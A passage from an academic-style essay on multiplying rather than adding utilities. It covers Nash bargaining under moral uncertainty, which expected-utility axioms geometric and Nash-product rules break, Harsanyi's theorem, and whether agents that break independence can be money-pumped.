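Here u₁ is the option's expected utility according to the first theory, p₁ is the person's credence in that theory, and d₁ is the theory's zero point. As with other components, splitting a theory into identical versions makes no difference if their credences add up to the original credence. But splitting can change the choice of a person who simply follows the most likely theory. A theory with 60 percent credence would win against one with 40 percent, but would lose if the person described it as two variants with 30 percent each.

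The standard alternative is the additive rule, which weights each theory's values by the credence in that theory and sums them. This again needs an exchange rate between theories, and it is hard to see what the rate could be if one theory only divides acts into permitted and forbidden and the other only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

The product instead needs a zero point for each theory, and moral theories have no obvious fallback outcome to supply one. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge, the bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. They consider several candidates for the fallback. To compare these, suppose a person has equal credence in two theories. The first gives X a utility of 9 and Y a utility of 4, and the second gives them 1 and 2.

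Each theory's zero point could be the value it assigns to the worst available option. The zero points are then 4 and 1, and the product is largest if the person tosses a fair coin between X and Y. In general, when two theories disagree about which of two options is better, maximising the product with these zero points gives each option a chance equal to the credence in the theory that favours it.

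Another candidate for the zero point is a lottery that picks a theory with probability equal to its credence and then follows the option that theory ranks highest. This gives zero points of 6.5 and 1.5, and the same coin toss is the only choice that leaves neither theory below its zero point. A third candidate is a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing. If doing nothing has utility 0 on both theories, the product is largest when the person picks X with 60 percent probability.

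One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples illustrates a further drawback of setting the zero point at the worst option. Abdullah awards grants and has four applications. He divides his credence between utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and utilitarianism that counts only humans.

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
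| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat study, the zero points are the lowest utilities, 10 and 0. With equal credences, eradicating the disease then has the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45. Adding the rat study lowers the first zero point to −50, so the products become 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease and 60 × 10 = 600 for cash. Abdullah now chooses cash, even though he would never fund the rat study.

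Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting each zero point at the worst option on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat study. But the leaflets do lie on the frontier, so the second zero point still rises from 0 to 9 if the applicants withdraw them. The best choice then changes from eradicating the disease to a coin toss between eradication and cash. Nash's condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice holds only if the zero points stay fixed.

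### Small credences and enormous stakes

The additive rule can let a theory that the person barely believes determine the choice. If the credence in the second theory is lowered to 1 percent and all of its utilities are multiplied by 1,000, the weighted sums are 18.91 for X and 23.96 for Y. The additive rule then picks Y, even though the 99 percent theory rates it as much worse. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. Because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, even a tiny credence that they are sentient leads her, under the additive rule, to spend nearly all her time and money on relieving their suffering.

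The product does not depend on units, so with worst-option zero points the person picks Y with a probability of only 1 percent. But this protection depends on the zero points. Suppose the fixed fallback is a catastrophe on the first theory, at −600, but almost as good as X on the second, at 0.9. Choosing Y over X then lowers the first theory's gain from 609 to 604 and raises the second's from 0.1 to 1.1. The first gain falls by less than 1 percent while the second grows elevenfold, so maximising the product means picking Y with certainty, even with 99 percent credence in the first theory.

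It is also unclear that a rule should ignore high stakes. Someone might have 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefer the taste of meat. Many people would think this person should avoid meat. If these are the only two options and each moral view's zero point is its worst option, maximizing the product means eating meat with a probability of 60 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether resistance to fanaticism is an advantage.

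### One bargain or many

The product can also respond to stakes if it covers several decisions at once. A theory may treat one decision as far more important than another, which requires no exchange rate with other theories. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, which cares mainly about the money, and common-sense morality, which cares mainly about not killing. Each cell below gives the utilitarian score first.

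| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Each theory gets the option it prefers on the decision it cares more about, and the utility is 9 on both theories. If they bargain over each decision separately, with each theory's zero point set at its worst option, neither has anything to trade. Jenny then tosses one coin to decide about the killing and another to decide about the money. All four results are equally likely, so the expected utility is 0 on both theories.

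With a fixed exchange rate, the additive rule gives the same answer either way. If the table's numbers are comparable, letting the two die beats killing one by 18 points in total, and reducing extinction risk beats helping homeless people by 18. Nobody can bargain over all of life's decisions at once, so an agent that multiplies has to decide how many to include. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any such limit would be arbitrary.

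Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to how the product treats compromise. James wants to divide a donation between fighting poverty and helping animals because he is unsure which matters more. If the good done rises in proportion to the money, maximising the product with worst-option zero points would divide the donation according to his credences. But a weighted coin toss for the entire sum scores just as highly, and few people who want to split a donation would be equally happy with that. One defence is that, if many donors tossed such coins, their total giving would be divided anyway. They reply that this confuses what one uncertain person should do with how a population should coordinate.

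In the 2019 draft, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the additive rule. This version creates an exchange rate by rescaling the theories so that their utilities are equally spread out. They consider fanaticism the best reason to disagree with this conclusion. In the published article, they conclude only that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

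### Giving each theory a budget

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Ergo*, 2025), a later defence of bargaining, starts from the zero point. It gives each moral theory an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other, and the zero point is the outcome if they make no deal. The credences therefore determine the zero point, and the theories' gains from a deal are multiplied with equal weights.

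Suppose Jane has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40 percent in one that favours local soup kitchens. No deal would benefit both theories' representatives, so each keeps its share and Jane divides her money 60 to 40. If each theory considers its own cause five times as good per dollar as the other, and we treat their units as equal, the additive rule would give all the money to deworming. Jane's split follows from who owns the money, and the product plays no part in it. James's problem therefore doesn't arise, because the representatives don't start from a coin toss for the whole sum.

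The product matters when a deal is possible. In another case, one theory says that creating happy people is good and the other that creating anyone is gravely wrong. Jane has equal credence in both. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The two theories value her donations at

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the effects cancel and both scores are 0. If both pay for malaria nets, both scores are 3. The product of the scores is

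(3m)² − (10f − 10c)²

which is largest when all the money goes to nets. Neither representative would buy nets alone, because whatever the other does, money spent on its own cause does more good by its own theory. They need a binding agreement, and the product selects a sensible one.

This approach resists fanaticism in the same way as before and also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Someone with 10 percent credence that they must give all their spare money to the poor, and 90 percent credence that giving is optional, may give 10 percent and keep the rest.

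Choices that can't be divided are harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's representative has a chance of winning the decision equal to the credence in that theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw. For example, a rescuer with equal credence in two views of animals' moral status can save trapped giraffes, trapped canaries or some of each. Saving the giraffes scores 10 on both views, saving the canaries scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second, and saving some of each scores 16 and 8. Without a deal, the first representative would choose the canaries and the second the giraffes, so the draw has expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Both representatives therefore agree to save some of each.

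No such deal is possible if the choice is whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. A lottery then decides, so someone with 10 percent credence in a theory that favours pushing would push with a probability of 10 percent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they offer a second version, in which the person takes whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select. This avoids killing at random, but when there are two options and no deal, the person must choose the option backed by most of their credence, even if the split is 51 to 49 and far more is at stake according to the minority theory. Bargaining then shares one of the main faults of following one's favourite theory.

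They also reply to the objection about Jenny's two decisions, arguing that a person's options are the plans that person can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the money together, so she should treat them as one choice, and maximizing the product then leads to the compromise worth 9 on both theories. She can't decide on a plan for her whole life, so she doesn't have to bargain over everything. They add that the additive rule has a similar problem if it rescales the theories to make them comparable. For instance, if Jenny rescales the theories to have equal ranges within each decision, the additive rule produces a tie in both decisions.

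This reply gives a reason for drawing the boundary in one place, but the boundary still moves with the decision-maker's abilities and information. If Jenny learns about the $1 million only after dealing with the first emergency, the representatives have nothing to trade during that emergency. Killing the one person is then permissible under this theory, although it would have been wrong if she had heard about the money an hour earlier.

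## Which expected-utility axioms does multiplying break?

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent with several values has to combine numbers twice, once across its values and once across the possible outcomes. It can add or multiply at each step, and if it adds at one and multiplies at the other, the order matters. At least four different rules have names like "geometric" or "Nash", and they don't all break the same axioms.

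Suppose a lottery leads to outcome 1 with probability p₁, outcome 2 with probability p₂, and so on. In outcome 1, Alice's utility above her zero point is a₁ and Bob's is b₁. Some rules also need a single number for the outcome's overall value, which we call v₁. The rules below use equal weights.

| Rule | Score of the lottery | Axiom at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected product | p₁a₁b₁ + p₂a₂b₂ + … | None |
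| Geometric expectation of one value | v₁^p₁ × v₂^p₂ × … | Continuity, if some value is 0 |
| Geometric average over components and chances | (a₁b₁)^p₁ × (a₂b₂)^p₂ × … | Continuity, if some value is 0 |
| Nash product | (p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …) × (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …) | Independence |

The next table applies them to three options that all give Alice and Bob an expected utility of 3 each. The geometric expectation of one value uses the sum of their utilities as that value.

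| Option | Expected product | Geometric expectation of the sum | Geometric average over both | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 each for certain | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Coin toss: 5 each or 1 each | 13 | 4.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Coin toss: 5 for one and 1 for the other | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

No two columns are the same. The Nash product gives all three options the same score because it depends only on each person's expected utility. The geometric average over both also depends on how widely each person's own utility varies, so it gives the two coin tosses the same score, lower than the third option's. Only the first two rules depend on whether the two people do well together or at each other's expense.

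### The expected product

Decision analysts have long multiplied utilities without giving up any of the VNM axioms. Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gave conditions under which a utility function over several attributes must be either a sum or a product. An attribute is any respect in which outcomes differ, such as the length or quality of a patient's life. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) developed the wider theory in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

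Suppose the patient's attitude to gambles over length is the same at every level of health. If 10 healthy years are exactly as good as a coin toss between 5 and 20 healthy years, then 10 years in pain are exactly as good as a coin toss between 5 and 20 years in pain. Length is then *utility independent* of quality. A VNM utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit, so changing the level of health can only shift and stretch the patient's scale for length. The utility of x years at quality y must therefore have the form

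u(x, y) = s(y) + t(y) × u(x, y*)

where y* is perfect health. Suppose also that zero years is the worst outcome at any quality, with utility 0. Putting zero years into the equation gives s(y) = 0. If a full life of x* years in perfect health has utility 1, putting in x* gives t(y) = u(x*, y). So

u(x, y) = u(x*, y) × u(x, y*)

which is a score for quality multiplied by a score for length. Bossert and Peters (1998), in *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice*, prove a version of this for any number of attributes. Keeney's conditions are ones that people can check against their own preferences, since each concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over one. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* ends with an application to a six-attribute problem about developing Mexico City's airport.

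The product gives each outcome a single number, however many values are multiplied, and an agent that maximises the ordinary expectation of that number satisfies all four expected-utility axioms. Such an agent can still favour balance. If Alice and Bob share $100 and Alice gets x dollars, the product x(100 − x) is largest when each gets $50, so wanting to divide money evenly is no reason to reject the axioms.

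The exponents now affect the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the agent can take a coin toss that sets both a and b to 5 or both to 1, or have both set to 3 for certain. If it maximises the expectation of ab, it prefers the coin toss, which has an expected value of 13 rather than 9. If it maximises the expectation of √(ab), both options have an expected value of 3, so it is indifferent. The two versions rank all certain outcomes the same way and disagree only about lotteries.

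For two components, the gap between multiplying first and taking expectations first has an exact size:

expected product = (Alice's expected utility × Bob's expected utility) + covariance

The covariance is the expected product of Alice's and Bob's deviations from their expected utilities. It is positive if the two tend to do well together and negative if one tends to gain when the other loses. In the table above it is 4 for the shared coin toss and −4 for the opposed one. Bossert and Peters miss this term when they move from outcomes to lotteries. They write the utility of a lottery as the product of its expected utilities on the separate attributes, which is correct if the attributes vary independently but not in general.

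Which version is appropriate depends on the problem. Suppose a collector needs both halves of a torn map and may open one of two boxes. The first box has an even chance of holding both halves and is otherwise empty. The second holds exactly one half, equally likely to be either. Each half has a 50 percent chance of being in whichever box the collector opens, so the Nash product is 1/4 for both boxes. The expected product is 1/2 for the first box and 0 for the second, which are the collector's chances of completing the map. But if the halves belong to two people who each want only their own, neither has any reason to prefer the first box.

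Ranking options by the expected product of people's utilities can go against what they all want. Suppose Alice and Bob can have a utility of 3 each for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 6 and the other 1. The toss offers each an expected utility of 3.5, so both prefer it, but the expected product is 9 for the certain option and 6 for the toss.

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why some such conflict is unavoidable. If individuals and society all satisfy the VNM axioms, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Fleurbaey concludes in *Assessing risky social situations* that anyone who wants to build in a preference for equality must give up either expected utility for society or respect for unanimous preferences. The expected product gives up unanimity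 over lotteries, and the Nash product gives up expected utility.

### One value, averaged geometrically

If every outcome has a positive value v, maximising the geometric expectation of v is the same as maximising the expectation of ln v, so the VNM axioms hold. They can fail if an outcome has a value of 0.

Take three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 100. Continuity requires some lottery between the worst and the best to be exactly as good as the middle one. A lottery with probability ε of the worst outcome scores

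0^ε × 100^(1−ε)

which is 100 if ε is zero and 0 if ε is anything more. It jumps over 1, so no such lottery exists. If the worst outcome were worth 0.001 instead of 0, a 40 percent risk of it would make the lottery exactly as good as the middle outcome. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the acceptable risk would be about 2 percent. The refusal to take any risk at all comes entirely from the exact zero.

The formula alone also violates independence. An outcome worth 4 beats one worth 2, but if we mix each with a 1 percent chance of an outcome worth 0, both mixtures score 0 and tie. We can restore independence, so that only continuity fails, by comparing the probabilities of a zero outcome first and using the products of the remaining factors only to break ties.

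A reader of the essay *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* objected that the question makes no sense, because utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation an agent's behaviour maximises. The objection is correct for utilities derived from choices between lotteries, but it doesn't apply if v measures how good outcomes are on some other basis, since two people could then agree on how good every outcome is and still disagree about how to average those values.

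### The equivalence theorem

The choice of average matters less than it seems, as the pseudonymous author StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, showed. The theorem covers a broad family of averages. Take any continuous function f that always rises, apply it to each value, take the ordinary expectation, and then undo f:

M(v) = f⁻¹(p₁f(v₁) + p₂f(v₂) + …)

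If f leaves values unchanged, M is the arithmetic expectation. If f is the logarithm, M is the geometric expectation. If f(v) = −1/v, M is the harmonic expectation, which is the reciprocal of the expected reciprocal. If f is a power of v, M is a power mean.

According to the theorem, an agent satisfies the VNM axioms if and only if some function V ranks lotteries as the agent does and gives every lottery the M-average of its outcomes' values. To prove it, let U = f(V). Since f always rises, U and V rank everything alike. Applying f to both sides of V = M(V) turns it into

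U = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …

which is the ordinary expected-utility formula. Undoing f turns an ordinary utility function back into V. (The values of U must lie where f⁻¹ is defined, but the choice of zero and unit is free, so we can usually move them there.)

One example is the traveller who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Each row below describes these preferences.

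| Average | Value of an outcome | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Average for the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | U | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Geometric | e^U | 1 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 2.12 |
| Harmonic | 1/(2 − U) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

Taking the geometric expectation of U itself contradicted the traveller's preferences because it gave the lottery a score of 0. Changing the average and the values together preserves those preferences.

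StrivingForLegibility points out that the theorem can also be read as an impossibility result. Any average in the family lies between the smallest and largest values it combines, so a lottery can never score higher than its best outcome. An agent that replaces the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, or with any other member of the family, therefore still can't strictly prefer a fair coin toss to both of its results.

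### Multiplying across everything

An agent could also use geometric averages for both steps, first across Alice and Bob within each outcome and then across the chances. The logarithm of the resulting score is

p₁(ln a₁ + ln b₁) + p₂(ln a₂ + ln b₂) + …

This is the ordinary expectation of a single utility function, ln a + ln b (with unequal weights, each logarithm is multiplied by its owner's weight). The agent therefore satisfies the VNM axioms whenever all the utilities are positive. Zeros cause the same problem as before.

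StrivingForLegibility proves more generally that when both steps use the same kind of average, they reduce to a single average, with the weights multiplied as probabilities are. For instance, if Alice has a weight of 0.7 and rain has a probability of 0.5, Alice's utility in the rain gets an exponent of 0.35. The additive rule also reduces to a single average, since a weighted sum of expected utilities is the expectation of the weighted sum. In both cases, the result is the same whether the agent combines the components or the chances first.

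Such an agent divides $100 evenly between Alice and Bob but sees no benefit in tossing a coin for the hat. To avoid zeros, suppose the winner's utility is 1 and the loser's is 0.1. Giving the hat to either person scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If Alice gets it with probability p, the score is 0.1^p × 0.1^(1−p), which is still 0.1. The Nash product, by contrast, rises from 0.1 when the winner is certain to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, with a fair toss.

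### Taking expectations first

The Nash product takes an arithmetic average over the chances and then a geometric average over the components, so the two steps don't collapse into one. With weights it is

(p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + …)ʷ × (p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …)¹⁻ʷ

Extended to any number of components, this is Garrabrant's exact definition of geometric rationality. Kaneko and Nakamura's ranking of lotteries uses it too.

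Researchers use the name "Nash welfare" for different rules, depending on whether they multiply before or after taking the expectation. *Optimal Voting* (2026) studies the voting rules that maximise expected social welfare, with Nash welfare as one case, so the multiplication comes first. With very many voters, the best of these rules uses no lottery. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) defines Nash social welfare as the product of people's expected gains compared with a uniformly random assignment, so the expectation comes first.

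The Nash product satisfies three of the VNM axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because the product gives every lottery a number, and numbers can always be ranked without cycles. Continuity holds because each person's expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, and the product changes smoothly with the expected utilities. This is true even when some outcomes give people zero. For example, a 1 percent chance that Alice and Bob both get 0 instead of 10 lowers each person's expected utility from 10 to 9.9 and the product from 100 to about 98.

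Multiplying breaks independence, as the hat example shows. Tossing a fair coin for the hat scores 1/4, while giving it to either person for certain scores 0. No VNM agent strictly prefers a lottery to all of its outcomes. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) makes the same point with an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people.

The example also shows directly that the Nash product violates independence. The two certain results are equally good, so independence requires that mixing each of them, half and half, with "Bob gets it" should give equally good mixtures. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just "Bob gets it", but the Nash product scores them 1/4 and 0. The same violation can occur without zeros. If the certain results gave utilities of (1, ½) and (½, 1), each would score 1/2, and the toss would score ¾ × ¾ = 9/16.

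The Nash solution violates a condition that Peitler calls *no benefit of randomisation*. If a group would choose some option when it can't use lotteries, that option must still be among the best when it can. Peitler lists five other conditions on bargaining solutions, including Pareto optimality and indifference to units, and shows that the Nash solution satisfies all of them.

### The couple who changed their fallback

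Breaking independence can also reverse a choice between two certain options. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant describes a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob's preference for Boston is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he might get a job in California. He would like living there far more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think the offer has an 80 percent chance of coming and will move to California if it does, but they need a fallback in case it doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones fit the story.

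| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Without California, the couple prefer Boston, whose product is 4, to Atlanta, whose product is 3. With an 80 percent chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob's is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, so the product is 18.04. With Boston as the fallback, the expected utilities are 2 and 8.4 and the product is only 16.8, so the couple now prefer Atlanta.

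Only the Nash product reverses its choice, as the scores under all four rules show.

| Rule | Atlanta | Boston | California, else Atlanta | California, else Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected product | 3 | 4 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| Geometric expectation of the sum | 4 | 4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Geometric average over both | 3 | 4 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Nash product | 3 | 4 | 18.04 | 16.8 |

For an agent that maximises expected utility, California adds the same amount to both plans, so the difference between them is 0.2 times the difference between Atlanta and Boston and has the same sign. Under the Nash product, California changes how much each person's share of the fallback matters. Choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's expected utility by 0.2 and lowers Bob's by 0.2. That is a 10 percent gain for her but only about a 2 percent loss for him, because he already expects more than 8.

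The reversal doesn't need a chance as high as 80 percent. If California has probability q, the score with Atlanta as the fallback minus the score with Boston is

(3 − q)(1 + 9q) − 2(2 + 8q) = (9q − 1)(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is between 1/9 and 1, so a chance of California just above 11 percent is enough to make the couple switch.

### How much of independence remains

Weaker versions of independence help to measure how far the Nash product departs from it. One is *betweenness*, which requires that a mixture of two lotteries never be better than both or worse than both. The hat violates this because a mixture can be better than both lotteries. But a mixture can never be worse than both, because the weighted geometric mean of its expected utilities is at least as large as the corresponding average of the two lotteries' scores.

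In *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991) proposed a still weaker axiom. Under *mixture symmetry*, if two lotteries are equally good, then a mixture with one third of the first and two thirds of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other proportions. Multiplying two people's expected utilities with equal weights satisfies this axiom. For instance, giving Alice the hat with probability 1/3 or 2/3 scores 2/9 either way.

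Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, used mixture symmetry to build a theory of fair social choice. They took up an example by the economist Peter Diamond, published in 1967, in which a government must give an indivisible good to one of two people. They combined mixture symmetry with continuity, respect for unanimous preferences, and a strict preference for a coin toss between two equally good options when people disagree about which is better. These conditions hold only if society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people with expected utilities a and b, one such family is

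λ(a² + b²) + 2ab

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. At λ = 0 this is twice the Nash product. At λ = 1 it would be (a + b)², which ranks lotteries exactly as the sum does. In the hat case, a certain winner scores λ and a fair toss scores (1 + λ)/2, so the toss is strictly better for every λ below 1. A rule can thus be very close to adding and still break independence.

The Nash product belongs to this family only in its simplest form, with two people and equal weights. With three people it is a product of three factors, so it is no longer quadratic and mixture symmetry can fail. Suppose one option gives three people utilities of 1, 1 and 4, and another gives them 2, 2 and 1. Both products are 4, but a lottery between the options scores about 5.56 if the first has a 1/3 chance and about 5.33 if it has a 2/3 chance. Unequal weights also break the symmetry with two people, because the best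 toss for the hat then favours the person with more weight.

### An additive replacement and its cost

Peitler's conditions lead to a different solution, which never needs a lottery. The arbitrator scales each person's utility so that failing to agree counts as 0 and their best available option counts as 1, then chooses the option with the largest sum. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. In the hat case, the two certain results and every lottery between them have a sum of 1, so the arbitrator may choose any of them.

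Within a single problem, this solution behaves like expected utility. It is less stable across problems because the scale depends on each person's best possible result. Peitler doesn't require the same preferences to apply to every problem, and replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker condition that applies only when removing options leaves everyone's best possible result unchanged.

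*Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences* (Sprumont 2018) gives an example of the resulting instability. One patient has disease A and another has disease B. For each disease there may be no treatment, a good one or an excellent one, with utilities of 0, ½ and 1 for the patient who has it. Relative utilitarianism is then indifferent between developing a good treatment for A alone and a good treatment for B alone. If researchers discover that an excellent treatment for B is impossible, a good one becomes the best possible outcome for the second patient and its utility rises to 1. Relative utilitarianism then ranks the good treatment for B above the one for A, even though neither treatment has changed.

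A Nash product with each person's zero point at their own worst outcome is unaffected by the discovery. The example slightly favours the product, since any plan that is certain to leave one patient with nothing scores 0 anyway. But Sprumont proves more generally, even when people disagree about probabilities, that weighted products of expected utilities are the only rankings that place one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, satisfy a continuity condition, and stay the same when new outcomes appear that nobody considers worse than their original worst. To obtain this stability, Sprumont does not require society to maximise expected utility, but still requires its ranking to be complete and transitive.

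## Is breaking the independence axiom a mistake?

The main theoretical argument against the Nash product is Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to a weighted sum instead. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it, the theorem adds one premise to the VNM axioms for the group and its members. This is *ex-ante Pareto*: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.)

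### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities each run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let V(a, b) be the group's utility for an outcome that gives Alice utility a and Bob utility b, with V(0, 0) = 0.

Compare two coin tosses. One leads to either (a, b) or (0, 0), and the other to either (a, 0) or (0, b). Alice has an even chance of a or 0 in both, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss, so by ex-ante Pareto the group must find them equally good. Since the group values a toss at its expected utility,

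½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b)

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b).

For Alice, a utility of a is exactly as good as a lottery that gives her 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. If Bob gets 0 either way, ex-ante Pareto requires the group to agree with her, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to Bob, which gives

V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1)

This is a weighted sum. The proof assumes that any result for Alice can occur together with any result for Bob. Mathematicians have proved the theorem without that assumption, but then the weights are not always unique.

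As long as everyone's expected utility is above zero, the Nash product rises whenever one person's expected utility rises and nobody's falls, so it satisfies ex-ante Pareto. The proof fails for the Nash product at the step that sets a toss's value equal to its expected utility. If a and b are both 1, each toss gives both people an expected utility of ½, so its Nash product is ¼. But the outcomes of the first toss have products of 1 and 0, while both outcomes of the second have products of 0, so an agent that satisfied independence would have to prefer the first toss.

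Adding the logarithms of people's utilities in each outcome keeps independence and gives up ex-ante Pareto instead. An even lottery between (1, 9) and (9, 1) gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to a certain (4, 4). But the rule picks (4, 4), because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9. Its defenders can reply that the lottery is certain to leave someone with only 1, and that people accept it only because they don't know who that will be.

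The economist Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but questioned its moral significance. Its utilities measure how people evaluate lotteries, and they may not be proportional to well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, adding utilities favours giving two people 5 units of well-being each (total utility 4.47) over giving one person 10 and the other 0 (total utility 3.16).

Building a concern for equality into the utilities also has a drawback, because the curve that converts well-being into utility also determines how people should treat risk. Someone with square-root utility must find 2.5 units of well-being for certain just as good as a coin toss between 10 and 0. So the group can only care about equality to the extent that its members should avoid risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that, if the group treats people impartially, everyone must have the same attitude to risk, which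 they find hard to believe.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the additive rule still needs an exchange rate. But it does show that if people's own preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and their unanimous preferences should count, a defender of the Nash product has to argue that the group may break independence.

### Paying to change the plan

The usual defence of independence is that anyone who breaks it can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of independence need different assumptions to defend them. The couple choosing a home prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but choose Atlanta as their fallback when there is an 80 percent chance of moving to California. They reverse a strict preference instead of just breaking a tie, so they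 violate a version that needs relatively few assumptions.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the best argument for independence is a result that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it meets two conditions. *Dynamic consistency* requires the agent to carry out the plans it makes. *Consequentialism*, which has a narrower meaning here than in ethics, requires each choice to depend only on what can still happen.

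Suppose the California job falls through, and someone offers to move the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a fee that lowers each partner's utility by 0.1. Whether they accept depends on how they make decisions over time.

A *naive* couple choose whatever looks best at each moment. Before the news, they plan on Atlanta. Afterwards, they pay the fee to switch to Boston, because Atlanta has a product of 3 and Boston minus the fee has a product of 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.61. They could have avoided the fee by choosing Boston as their fallback at the start.

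A *sophisticated* couple predict that they would change their minds, so they don't count on reaching Atlanta. But they would pay for a contract that forced them to go there. If it costs each of them 0.1 whatever happens, their expected utilities are 2.1 and 8.1, and the product of 17.01 is higher than the 16.8 they get with Boston as the fallback. They have then paid for a plan they could have followed for free. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers avoid money pumps, but this was corrected after the philosopher Elliott Thornley raised the problem.

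A *resolute* couple choose the best plan and then carry it out. Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

| Couple | What they do | Nash product, judged before the news |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plan on Atlanta, then pay to switch to Boston | 16.59 |
| Sophisticated, no contract | Plan on Boston | 16.80 |
| Sophisticated, with contract | Pay to be bound to Atlanta | 17.01 |
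| Resolute | Plan on Atlanta and go there | 18.04 |

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, also defends agents that break independence. On this approach, such an agent shouldn't evaluate its remaining options as if the chances it had earlier never existed. If a fallback gives Alice a and Bob b, the couple should continue to score it as

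(1.6 + 0.2a) × (8 + 0.2b)

even after losing California. The 1.6 and the 8 are what California contributed to their expected utilities. Atlanta still scores higher than Boston, so the couple have no wish to switch and refuse to pay the fee.

Garrabrant gives the same answer. The couple are happy to move to Atlanta, because Bob did so well in the possible worlds where the job came through that he can accept doing worse in this one. Garrabrant calls them *updateless* because they still care about the worlds in which California happened, even after learning that it is impossible. In his view, even if they had never discussed a fallback, they should ask what they would have agreed to in advance and do that.

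So the threat of exploitation doesn't settle the matter. An agent can break independence and keep its money, as long as it gives up consequentialism in Hammond's sense. A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* accepted this but pointed out that something can be possible without being a good idea.

### The costs of sticking to a plan

In reply to the same essay, Thornley cited a dilemma from Gustafsson's work. If a resolute couple prefer Boston when the time comes to move to Atlanta, they act against their own preferences by moving. If they have changed their preferences to fit the plan, they have abandoned the preferences they were supposed to be defending.

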